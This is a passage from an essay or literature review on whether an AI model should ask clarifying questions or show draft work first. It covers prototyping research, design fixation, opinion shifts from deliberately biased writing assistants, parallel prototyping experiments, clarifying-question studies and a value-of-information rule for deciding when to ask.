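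Textbook advice reflects this. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) summarises it as using interviews to get an overview and clear up misunderstandings, and prototypes for requirements that people can't express or haven't yet decided. This is close to asking clients about facts and using drafts to learn their tastes, which is how many engineers treat clients who can't say what they want until they see it. But the advice rests on separate studies of questions and prototypes, none of which tested the two together.

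### Prototypes to keep and prototypes to throw away

Engineers build a throwaway prototype to find out what people need, then discard it and write the real system from scratch. They keep an evolutionary prototype and improve it until it becomes the product. The choice affects how much care goes into the first version and what a client's approval of it means.

*A Method for Extracting and Stating Software Requirements* (Ravid and Berry, 2000) describes how a throwaway prototype helped Ravid's team clarify the requirements for a simulator of infrared scenes. The simulator would completely change how its users worked, and they struggled to say what they needed and couldn't read the team's diagrams. After several frustrating attempts at a specification, the team quickly built a prototype of the interface, which exposed major misunderstandings and contradictory requirements. The team then threw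 the prototype away and started again. The finished system had more than 200,000 lines of code.

The trouble came later, when outside reviewers inspected the project. Ravid kept using the prototype to answer their questions, until one of them asked, "Where is all this information written?" Some of it wasn't written down. The people who had built the prototype knew which parts mattered, but a new programmer couldn't have told from looking at it.

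Ravid and Berry explain why a prototype is a poor record of what people agreed. Some of its behaviour is an accident of building in a hurry, and some is left over from ideas the client has already rejected. If a function is missing, the client may not want it, or the team may have thought it too obvious to include. They recommend writing down beforehand which questions the prototype is meant to settle. An assistant could do this in a sentence, for example by saying that a draft speech is for choosing the tone and that its story about a bicycle is a placeholder.

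Clients may also mistake a mock-up for the finished product. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) argues that a polished interface has always tempted people to do this, and that generated code makes the temptation stronger because the prototype now works as well as looking finished. The engineers who built earlier prototypes generally knew which corners they had cut. Someone who has a model generate a program may have no idea, and can put it into use straight away. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) likewise recommends generated code for mock-ups and proofs of concept, and warns of risks in finished or safety-sensitive systems. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write the code.)

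*Disposable Implementations* (2026) quotes the programmer Martin Fowler, who argued in 2014 that the best code you can write now is often code you'll discard in a couple of years. Discarding code is not a sign of failure, but this approach works only if someone actually discards the code.

### Prototypes made by language models

Language models have made prototypes much faster to build. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), a cycle of building and checking that typically took weeks can now take seconds or minutes. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026), a study of industrial practice, found three practitioners using AI to prototype interfaces. A product owner, the person who decides what a software team builds next, can now change a clickable mock-up during a conversation with a customer. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements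 Engineering* (2026) predicts that clients will choose between several contrasting prototypes before anyone has explored the requirements.

Researchers have mostly tested whether the generated prototypes are good. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, Kolthoff (2026) developed several methods for turning written requirements into interface designs, and concluded from crowdworkers' ratings of the designs that the methods are highly effective. But the requirements were fixed before the model produced anything, so the ratings can't show whether seeing a design leads a client to better requirements.

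*Usable but Conventional* (2026) had participants rate ten prototypes of one system, five made by people and five by AI tools such as Lovable and Uizard. It describes the AI-generated ones as usable but conventional. A conventional design may be fine as a product, but it is less useful for finding out what is special about a client's needs, because a generic draft doesn't prompt people to mention the details particular to them.

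Models have also reduced the work of asking. *LLMREI* (2025) tested chatbots that interview clients about their requirements and found that the chatbots made about as many mistakes as human interviewers. It still recommends human interviewers for sensitive or complex cases, where people may leave important things unsaid.

*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) compared untrained interviewers who had AI help with trained interviewers who had none. The AI wrote the list of questions, tracked which topics were still to come and suggested follow-up questions on demand. Interviewers with AI covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5) but asked more follow-up questions about each (3.43 against 1.15), or roughly twice as many in total. Whether that is better depends on which topics they missed. The groups differed in both training and AI help, so the comparison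 can't separate their effects.

There is still an argument for writing requirements down even when prototypes are easy to build. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends writing a specification before an AI assistant writes any code, because it stops the model from guessing at requirements. It recommends this even for prototypes and one-off features, whose specifications wouldn't be worth maintaining afterwards.

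### When building takes seconds

In 1982 a prototyping team worked for up to five weeks before anyone could react to the result. A language model can write a program of that size in minutes, so the 259-hour difference between the two groups is weak evidence about whether an assistant should build or ask. Faster building also weakens an old argument for writing a specification first. Kwan and Berry repeat an estimate that an error costs about 200 times as much to fix after delivery as during requirements work. If a model can rewrite the whole program for very little money, that ratio should be much smaller, at least until other people start to rely on the program.

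Trying out a prototype still takes as long as ever. The course leaders at UCLA tested each program together and then again separately, and they were well placed to judge the programs because one of them, Boehm, had published the cost model. Most people who ask an assistant for a program will click on a few things and decide whether they like it. Trying five contrasting prototypes would take five times as long as trying one, so they would probably try each less thoroughly.

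Suppose a volunteer asks an assistant for a web page where local groups can book the village hall, and gets a working page a few minutes later. The volunteer books a test evening, likes the calendar and asks for bigger buttons. This kind of trial is good at finding problems with ease of use, which is where the prototyped programs of 1982 did well. It won't reveal what happens when two groups book the same evening at the same moment, or that the choir has the hall every Thursday. The assistant should handle simultaneous bookings correctly without asking. Only the volunteer knows about the choir, but the assistant can ask about regular bookings in the message that delivers the page.

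## How does seeing a draft change what people ask for?

The main objection to drafting first is that a draft can change what people want, when it is meant to reveal it. For example, a volunteer who likes a draft booking page for a village hall has seen only one version, and might like it less beside another. People also keep parts of a draft that they would never have asked for, and sometimes adopt opinions expressed in it.

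In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested how much people's approval of a design depends on having nothing to compare it with. They drew three versions of a touch-screen control for home heating and cooling on index cards. All three had the same functions, but one used round dials, one drop-down menus, and one timelines with sliders. A team member played the computer, swapping and marking the cards as participants pressed the "buttons". Of the 48 participants, all students or recent graduates, twelve tried all three designs and the other 36 tried one each, twelve per design. Everyone did the same four tasks and then answered questions on a ten-point scale.

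| Design | Average rating when seen alone | Average rating when seen with the others | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round dials | 9.08 | 8.13 | 0.004 |
| Drop-down menus | 8.83 | 8.39 | 0.064 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 | 0.014 |

Every design scored lower among people who saw all three than among people who saw only one, although the drop for the menus could be chance. The dials ranked first among people who saw one design and the menus ranked first among people who saw all three, but the gap between them was small both times.

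Tohidi and colleagues also counted comments in half of the video recordings, and report that people praised each design less when they saw all three, mostly because they divided their praise among more designs. The averages add up to about seven positive comments from someone who saw three designs, compared with five or six from someone who saw one. The difference in criticism was larger, with nearly twelve negative comments from someone who saw three designs and fewer than two from someone who saw one. For individual designs, the increase in criticism was significant only for the timelines, which had the lowest ratings. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it, while three of the twelve who saw all three rejected one outright.

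Tohidi and colleagues think people hold back criticism because they don't want to disappoint the experimenter, and that showing three designs makes it clear nobody is committed to any of them. If politeness is the whole explanation, the effect might be weaker with an AI assistant. But people also struggle to judge something when they have nothing to compare it with, as Hsee's dictionary study showed, and that difficulty doesn't depend on who made it. Tohidi's experiment can't separate the two explanations.

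People who saw three designs did not suggest significantly more improvements to any of them. Tohidi and colleagues had expected more suggestions, and concluded that this kind of test finds problems, not solutions. An assistant will probably learn more by asking what is wrong with a draft than by asking how to improve it.

### Fixation and anchoring

Designers call it fixation when people stay close to an example they have seen, even when other solutions would work better. Jansson and Smith demonstrated this in 1991 by giving two groups the same design problem and showing only one group an example solution. According to *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), the groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the group that saw the example produced designs more like it. In a later experiment, people who saw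 an example also produced less original designs. People in such experiments sometimes copy features that don't suit the task.

Anchoring similarly affects judgements of amount. People start from a figure they have seen and adjust it too little, as the casino gamblers seem to have done when pricing the long shot. For example, a user who would have asked for a 200-word birthday speech might read a 400-word draft first, ask for something "a bit shorter", and be content with 330 words. The assistant would then assume the user had wanted 330 words all along.

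Copying isn't always bad. *Prototyping Dynamics* (Dow, Fortuna and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier research in which people who saw many examples still produced work as novel as anyone else's, and borrowed when they had no better idea. Someone who has never written a speech may be glad to copy a draft's "welcome, story, toast" structure. Fixation does more harm when the user had something better to say but saw the draft before saying it.

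### Pictures and prose from AI

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues ran an experiment with 60 people who had some experience of visual design. Each had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as possible for a friendly chatbot. Everyone saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked without help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney. Raters counted how many of the example's features appeared in the sketches.

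From their statistical model, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues estimate that participants copied about 3.3 of the example's 14 features per sketch without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. There is strong evidence that AI images increased copying, but image search increased it nearly as much. The evidence is weaker that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches (76% probability) or their variety (86%). Some participants stopped copying the example and started copying Midjourney's pictures, which the researchers call fixation displacement. A user who dislikes a first draft and asks for another may likewise just become attached to the second.

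This makes it hard to learn anything from what the user keeps. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) raises the problem for studies where people design health apps with generative AI. When the AI turns someone's idea into a working prototype, researchers can't easily tell which features reflect the person and which came from the system. Similarly, if the invented bicycle story is still in the birthday speech after three rounds of edits, the user may love it or may have stopped noticing it.

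For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side offered a continuation whenever the writer paused. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking.

Participants started with their own ideas, but the suggestions often arrived before they had finished thinking. After that, they mostly judged the assistant's sentences. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Many accepted anything they broadly agreed with, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but took several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could always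 change the text later.

Users will say a draft looks good whether it is what they wanted or merely not wrong, which is a much lower standard. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, about a third of them without AI. People who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after allowing for text they had accepted directly. Deleting the assistant's sentences would therefore not have removed all of its influence.

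Those logs came from an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The assistant's slant affected both what participants wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, March 2026) found the same thing in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News, 2026). Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that warning people beforehand or debriefing them afterwards did not reduce the shift (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*).

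It is unclear how far this applies to complete drafts. The researchers had biased these assistants on purpose, and participants wrote the text with them. *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* (Digital Watch) reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did, possibly because people felt they had written the views themselves. By that reasoning, reading a finished draft should have less effect. But *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which longer, paragraph-length suggestions were especially influential. A birthday speech contains few opinions that could influence the user, but someone who asks for a letter to a newspaper before deciding what they think is in roughly the position of Bhat's participants.

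### Several drafts at once

The usual remedy is to show people alternatives. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) tested a version of this in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*. Thirty-three people, none of them professional designers, each made five trial web advertisements for a design magazine and then a final one. The serial group received a critique after every trial. The parallel group received critiques of the first three trials together, then of the other two together. Both groups had the same amount of time and received the same number of comments, which an experimenter picked from a prepared list.

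The final advertisements ran on the social network MySpace for 15 days.

| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million appearances | 445 | 398 |
| Average time each visitor spent on the magazine's site | 31 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Rating by editors and advertising professionals, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Participants who described the critiques as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

The evidence for a difference in clicks is weaker than it looks. There were only 501 clicks, and a simple comparison of the two totals gives p ≈ 0.2, though an analysis of individual advertisements' click rates found a significant difference. The data from the first five days are more convincing. Both groups' advertisements had appeared almost equally often by then, and the parallel group's had received 44 clicks, compared with 26 for the other group's.

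Raters judged the parallel group's work more varied, which is consistent with early criticism making people polish their first idea. But participants with more varied trials did not make better final advertisements. The benefit may instead have come from comparing several critiques side by side, or from taking them less personally. An assistant's user has less reason to take criticism of a draft personally, because the assistant wrote it.

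*Prototyping Dynamics* is closer to an assistant's situation, because people had to react to work they hadn't made. Its 84 participants worked in pairs on advertisements for a charity. Each spent half an hour alone making either one advertisement or three, then discussed the work with their partner for ten minutes. Some of those who had made three showed all of them, and others showed only their favourite. Everyone then made a final advertisement alone.

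| | Clicks per million appearances | Average rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Made three, showed three | 1,072 | 3.89 |
| Made three, showed the best | 735 | 3.63 |
| Made one, showed it | 775 | 3.71 |

Making three advertisements and showing one was no better than making only one, so the extra versions helped only when the partner saw them. An assistant that writes several drafts in the background and shows only the one it judges best would probably lose this benefit too. In their slides, Dow and colleagues quote a participant who was shown a single advertisement and said "Um, yeah...". Another, who had seen several, said that a particular advertisement was a bit plain and needed a stronger background colour. However, people who saw three advertisements also had more to copy. They borrowed 32 features from their partners, compared with 18 and 19 in the other groups, so richer criticism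 doesn't fully explain the benefit.

In *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (2022), Murphy, Floresca and colleagues had 46 first-year engineering students design 3D-printed devices over seven weeks. The devices used rubber bands to launch a foam ball into a cluster of cups ten feet away. Half the students submitted two prototypes at once, half submitted one after the other, and then everyone made a final version. Nobody received expert advice on the quality of their design. In the final contest, nine of the 23 students who submitted both prototypes at once scored any points, compared with three of the 23 who submitted one at a time. Murphy and colleagues report p = 0.044, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.09. They also note that an earlier experiment by Dow's group, in which people built containers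 to protect a falling egg, found no difference.

Students in the parallel group said they would have preferred the other group. Envy may have contributed, since the two groups knew about each other, but the preference was strong. Users may also prefer getting one draft at a time, even if they would give better answers after seeing two.

The biggest limitation in applying these studies to an assistant is that Dow's participants made their own advertisements and Murphy's students designed and tested their own launchers. They could learn from that work, while an assistant's user only reads. Tohidi's participants, and Dow's pairs during their ten-minute discussions, are more like an assistant's users. Those results support the narrower claim that people criticise more freely and more specifically when they see alternatives, but they don't show that users who read two drafts end up with a better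 speech.

Alternatives can also steer people's choices. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters (all made by hand, despite the title) and asked which they liked most. When the posters ranged from very sparse to very busy, people chose one of the two middle ones 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In sets of similar posters the figure was 34%, but that comparison is doubtful because those sets contained four posters in the middle style and only two counted toward the figure. The middle posters may also have been better. Still, Chen and Jiao point out that the result fits the compromise effect, the tendency to prefer an option that lies between two others. An assistant that offers a solemn speech, a hilarious one and something in between may learn only that the user avoids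 extremes, a problem it can avoid by offering two drafts, since neither would be a middle option.

AI drafts tend to resemble one another. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) explains that separate sessions with a language model produce similar outputs even when the prompts differ superficially. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individual creative work but made different people's ideas more alike. A user who asks for three versions of a speech may therefore get the same speech in different words, unless the assistant decides beforehand how the versions should differ.

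### Drafts that are easy to disagree with

A rough draft shows that nobody is committed to it yet. *Inkspire* (2025), a sketching tool for designers, builds on research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches, and tries showing AI images in a less finished form. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers AI text that was broken up, delayed or deliberately ambiguous. Some picked keywords out of the fragments or used the delay to think for themselves, but these changes didn't help everyone.

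A draft speech should probably be rough in its content but not in its sentences. If the prose is clumsy, the user will complain about that, and the assistant will learn nothing about tone. A gap in square brackets, such as "[something he always does]", is obviously unfinished and shows the user where to add a fact that only they know. It is also less likely than an invented memory to be left in the final speech by mistake.

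If the assistant shows two drafts, they should differ only in the thing it is unsure about. Suppose one is funny, short and addressed to the father, and the other is serious, long and addressed to the guests. If the user picks the first, they may have liked any one of those three features, any two, or all three, so there are seven possible explanations. If the drafts differ only in humour, the obvious explanation is that the user preferred the funny one.

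A drawback of this method is that users can't compare alternatives to what the drafts have in common. If both drafts address the father, a user who would rather speak to the guests may not think of it. The assistant should therefore list its main assumptions above the drafts, so that the user reads them before becoming attached to a version. None of these experiments tested where assumptions should go. General warnings about bias had no effect on Williams-Ceci's participants, so a vague line such as "feel free to change anything" is unlikely to help much. A specific one, such as "I've assumed you are the one speaking", at least gives the user something to correct.

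Here is a bad two-draft reply to the request for a speech for a father who turns 70 on Saturday:

> Here are two openings for your speech!
>
> A: "Seventy candles, Dad! The fire brigade is on standby. I still remember you running behind my first bicycle, shouting that you hadn't let go."
>
> B: "Good evening, everyone, and thank you for travelling so far. Tonight we honour a man whose devotion to his family and his work has inspired us all."
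>
> Which do you prefer?

A user who chooses A may want jokes, or a childhood memory, or a speech that talks to Dad instead of about him. The assistant has also invented the bicycle again, along with guests who have travelled a long way. A better reply would be:

> I've assumed you're giving the speech, you'll speak directly to your father, and it should last about three minutes. These rough openings differ only in how much they tease him.
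>
> A: "Dad, you're seventy, and you still [something he always does]. We've given up hoping you'll grow out of it."
>
> B: "Dad, you're seventy, and you still [something he always does]. I hope you never stop."
>
> Which is closer, and what's wrong with it?

The openings take only a few seconds to read and differ only in the last sentence, so the user's choice mainly shows whether they want teasing. The assistant ends by asking for a fault, which Tohidi's participants were good at identifying once they had a comparison. The question also makes it easy for the user to say that even the closer version is wrong.

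This reply can still displace an idea the user already had. If the daughter meant to tell the story of her father's all-night drive, two neat openings about his habits may lead her to look for a habit instead. Bhat's participants lost their own ideas when suggestions arrived too early, so a user with a story in mind would do better to type a rough version before reading any draft.

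## What happens when asking and showing are tested against each other?

Some experiments have compared asking people questions with showing them examples or finished answers to react to. Questions have mostly done well, especially when they concern a concrete example. But people who have answered questions spend less time checking the draft that follows and accept more of its mistakes.

### Five minutes to explain a preference

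In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people up to five minutes each to tell GPT-4 about one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some people wrote a description on their own. Others judged examples GPT-4 made up, answered its yes-or-no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"), or answered its open questions, such as ones about their hobbies. For the article topic, two more groups judged real articles from an existing collection. Each method had between 19 and 31 people per topic.

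Participants then said yes or no to a new set of cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers. Its score was the probability it gave the person's actual answer. If it put 80% on "yes" and the person said no, it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues tracked the improvement minute by minute, so a method did better if it improved the predictions early.

Yes-or-no questions were the most consistent method, beating self-written descriptions on all three topics, although the bread groups were too small to establish significance. Open questions did particularly well on articles, where they significantly beat asking people to judge real articles from the collection. For email addresses, made-up examples were the only one of GPT-4's three methods that led to significantly better predictions than having no information about the person.

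One likely reason for the difference is that a question about health covers hundreds of articles, while an example covers one. Email rules are mostly about odd cases, which people don't think of until they see them. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' own descriptions of email addresses than with no information, though this could be noise.

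People generally found it less mentally demanding to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions than to write a description. They also overestimated how well their descriptions covered their preferences. For articles, they rated this coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterwards.

The made-up examples weren't quite drafts, because nobody had asked GPT-4 to write an article. In the final test, participants also judged single cases, as the example groups had been practising, so if anything the test favoured examples over questions. Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted, unlike in the experiments with biased writing assistants. But GPT-4 wasn't promoting a view here, and participants weren't using it to write.

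### Questions made from drafts

In programming by example, a user highlights a few pieces of data in a messy file, and the software writes a program to extract the rest. A huge number of programs can fit those few highlights, so the software may choose the wrong one.

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, had 29 people extract data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. All three versions of the software showed what its best program would extract, which amounts to a draft. One did nothing more, another let people browse alternative programs described in English, and the third asked questions. To create a question, it ran the alternative programs on the user's file and found the first place where their results differed. When extracting authors from a bibliography, for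 example, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Each participant used a different version for each file.

Both additions reduced errors without slowing people down, and there was no significant difference between them. The evidence was stronger for questions (p = 0.01) than for browsing (p = 0.06). Participants found the questions more useful, rating them 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.2 for the browser. Fifteen people rated the questions higher, and four rated the browser higher. From these ratings alone, one would have expected browsing to leave many more errors than it did.

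The browser's benefit is surprising because only 13 of the 29 people used it, while 27 used the questions. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people who had the browser may simply have looked at their results for longer. The browser also made people read descriptions of programs, which is harder than comparing two extracted tables, so the study was a weak test of showing alternatives, though a better one of adding a question to a draft. More than 50 other people quit before the last task, so the ratings come from the more patient users.

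In programming, an assistant can also combine asking and showing by asking the user about a test, which specifies what a program should do with a particular input. Suppose a user wants a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". It isn't clear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that writes several candidate programs in the background, then shows the user a test in which "aa_bb_cc" counts and asks whether that is right.

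Such a test is a small draft because it is part of the work and stays with the finished program if the user approves it. It is also a clarifying question because the assistant uses the reply to discard candidates before showing any. The user judges one line and doesn't need to have noticed that the request was ambiguous.

The assistant chooses its test by running every candidate against every test it has written. It prefers the test that divides the candidates most evenly:

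$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{size of the smaller group}}{\text{size of the larger group}}$$

With five candidates, a test scores 2/3 if two pass and three fail, 1/4 if one passes and four fail, and 0 if all five pass. An even split removes about half the candidates whichever way the user answers.

Fifteen programmers tried three versions of this assistant on three short tasks. In each task they had to find the one correct program among five. One version showed all five programs immediately. Another first had people confirm or reject two tests, and the third gave them the test inputs and had them supply the outputs.

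| | Programs shown immediately | Confirm or reject tests first | Supply outputs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Confirming tests significantly improved correctness compared with seeing the programs immediately, and both kinds of test reduced mental load. The differences in time could be due to chance. Some of the improvement came from having less to read, since answering the tests correctly removed one or two wrong programs. But picking at random from the three or four that remained would have been right only 25% to 33% of the time, so people must have used the tests for more than narrowing the list. Fakhoury and colleagues noticed that people without tests struggled to ask about a confusing task until they had thought of an example themselves.

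Supplying an output is harder than checking one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. Everyone who was shown the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the answer 0 correctly agreed that the answer was right. When people had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. A mistake like that makes the assistant discard the correct program.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a much larger test without people, in which a hidden correct program answered for the user. On one set of problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one test that the simulated user could only accept or reject, and 85% when the simulated user could also correct the output. The 15 programmers, however, did worse when they had to supply outputs, although that difference wasn't significant. Supplying an output is harder than accepting or rejecting one, but the simulation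 can make it look like the better question to ask because the simulated user never makes mistakes.

Easy questions also have a risk, because people who agreed that the answer was 0 might have agreed with a wrong answer of 3. Participants did reject the wrong tests they saw, but the mistakes in those tests were fairly obvious.

For the birthday speech, the nearest equivalent would be to show a single line, such as one about forty happy years of marriage, and ask whether it fits before writing the rest.

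### How many questions people will answer

Search engines have asked clarifying questions for longer than chatbots have. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had 101 paid participants look for a product whose description they had just read. The system asked yes-or-no questions about the product's features and, after each answer, showed pictures of the 16 most likely products. It corrected any wrong answers from one group before using them, and used the other group's answers as given.

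| | Wrong answers corrected (53 people) | Answers used as given (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
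| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Each answer took about seven seconds. When Zou and colleagues asked the first group afterwards how many questions they would be willing to answer, about half said six to ten. This probably overstates people's patience, because the participants were paid and could see from the pictures that they were making progress. We also can't tell how willingness falls with each further question, since many people stopped only because they had found the product. The proportion of wrong answers stayed roughly level, so people who got tired seem to have stopped answering instead of answering carelessly.

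The wrong answers are more worrying, because these people had just read the description. Almost all the answers to a few questions were wrong, perhaps because the questions were ambiguous. An assistant that treats every answer as certain will sometimes base a draft on a wrong one.

A bad clarifying question can be worse than none. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for topics such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. For that topic, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five options, and a bad one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Bad questions led to poorer searches and lower satisfaction. A good follow-up question repaired some of the damage, but people who had seen a bad one still explored the results less. People did best, and finished sooner, when the system showed only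 its good questions. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that even mediocre questions were harmful, and that leaving them out may be better.

People using a search engine can skip a question and click on a result, but *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that this may not be possible in a speech-only system. A chatbot that replies with only a question is closer to the speech-only system, so a bad question from it probably does more harm than these web experiments suggest. The same survey describes research on online discussions in which people were very likely to answer questions about which of several meanings they had intended. The number of suggested answers seems to matter less. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), it made little difference to how often people clicked on one.

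### Questions make people less careful

The most direct comparison for today's assistants is *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation of about 200 words straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation based on their answers.

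Two of the three recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, if someone said they wanted to install the lock themselves, the assistant might choose one they could install but that took two weeks to arrive, when the requirement was to install it within one.

| | Recommendation straight away | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
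| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged when correct | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged when it had a mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad recommendations by similar amounts. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people were about as good at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because without questions the assistant chose between the possible preferences at random, which gave people more to object to. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11% when the assistant asked first.

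People accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions. They also pointed out the mistake less often (23% against 37%). They may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or the paragraph may have looked right because it followed their answer. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but either way, an assistant should probably check its own work most carefully on the topics it has asked about.

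People who got a recommendation immediately asked for changes 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who answered questions first. The experiment stopped after people had written down what they would change, so nobody saw a revised draft. The extra requests might have led to a better result or just to more work. Asking saved about 46 seconds of reading and evaluation per recommendation, not counting the time people spent answering the two questions. If answering took longer than that, asking was slower overall.

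### Beginners and experts

These experiments barely test the plausible idea that beginners need examples and experts prefer questions, because most of their participants had relevant experience. Mayer and colleagues found no link between programming experience and errors, but only one of their 29 participants had never programmed. Eleven of the 15 programmers in Fakhoury's study had used Python for more than five years. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 147 of the 180 people used generative AI at least weekly.

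In the product search, the proportion of wrong answers varied more from person to person than from product to product. Zou and colleagues think this may reflect differences in knowledge. If so, that is a reason to give beginners a "not sure" option. Fakhoury and colleagues similarly recommend letting people skip a test, because a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

### The missing experiment

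None of these studies compares the finished work of a group that started with questions to that of a group that started with a first draft. Some newer studies address related questions. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students compared two sets of clarifying questions about code, which can show which questions are better but not whether to ask any. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares a plain prompt, a prompt improved with a checklist, and a prompt that makes the model ask first, on both the quality of the answer and the effort of the exchange.

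A better experiment would recruit people who need something written, such as a speech they will give, because they would have real facts to supply and tastes they hadn't fully worked out. One group would answer questions first, another would get a draft first, and a third would get a draft with stated assumptions and one question. Everyone could revise until they had something they were willing to use. The researchers would count all the time each person spent, including reading and answering, and have independent judges rate the results. They would also follow up with the speakers after the speeches.

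To find out which mistakes survived, the researchers could ask each person for a list of important facts a week earlier, so that writing the list was less likely to prompt them. Every group would need both beginners and experienced writers. If each person judged one result, each group would also need nearly 200 people to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 46% and 60%, the overall acceptance rates in Zheng's experiment.

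Testing on language models that play the users would be much cheaper than testing on people. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. The methods that worked better on simulated users generally also worked better on real ones in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the one about whether stealing bread is moral. Simulated users would also need to make the mistakes people make, such as answering 3 when the smallest missing number is 0.

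## How can the cost of a question be weighed against the cost of a wrong draft?

Asking a question always takes some of the user's time. A draft based on a guess saves that time if the guess is right, but wastes more if it's wrong. Decision theorists compare such options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### What an answer is worth

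The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea, which they trace to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer, to assistants built on language models. The assistant first estimates how good its best action would be if it acted now. It then imagines each answer the user might give, works out the best action after each, and averages the results according to how likely the answers are. The difference is what the question is worth:

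$$\text{value of a question} = \text{expected result after the answer} - \text{expected result of acting now}$$

The assistant asks only if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

By this rule, an answer that wouldn't change the draft is worth nothing, however unsure the assistant is. If it would write the same birthday speech for a restaurant as for a garden, it has no reason to ask where the party is. An answer's value also depends on the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess about an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10, so removing the same amount of doubt was worth ten times as much in the medical task.

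The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it sometimes kept asking questions when it should have stopped. In a test with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 0.2-point penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing would have scored 0.

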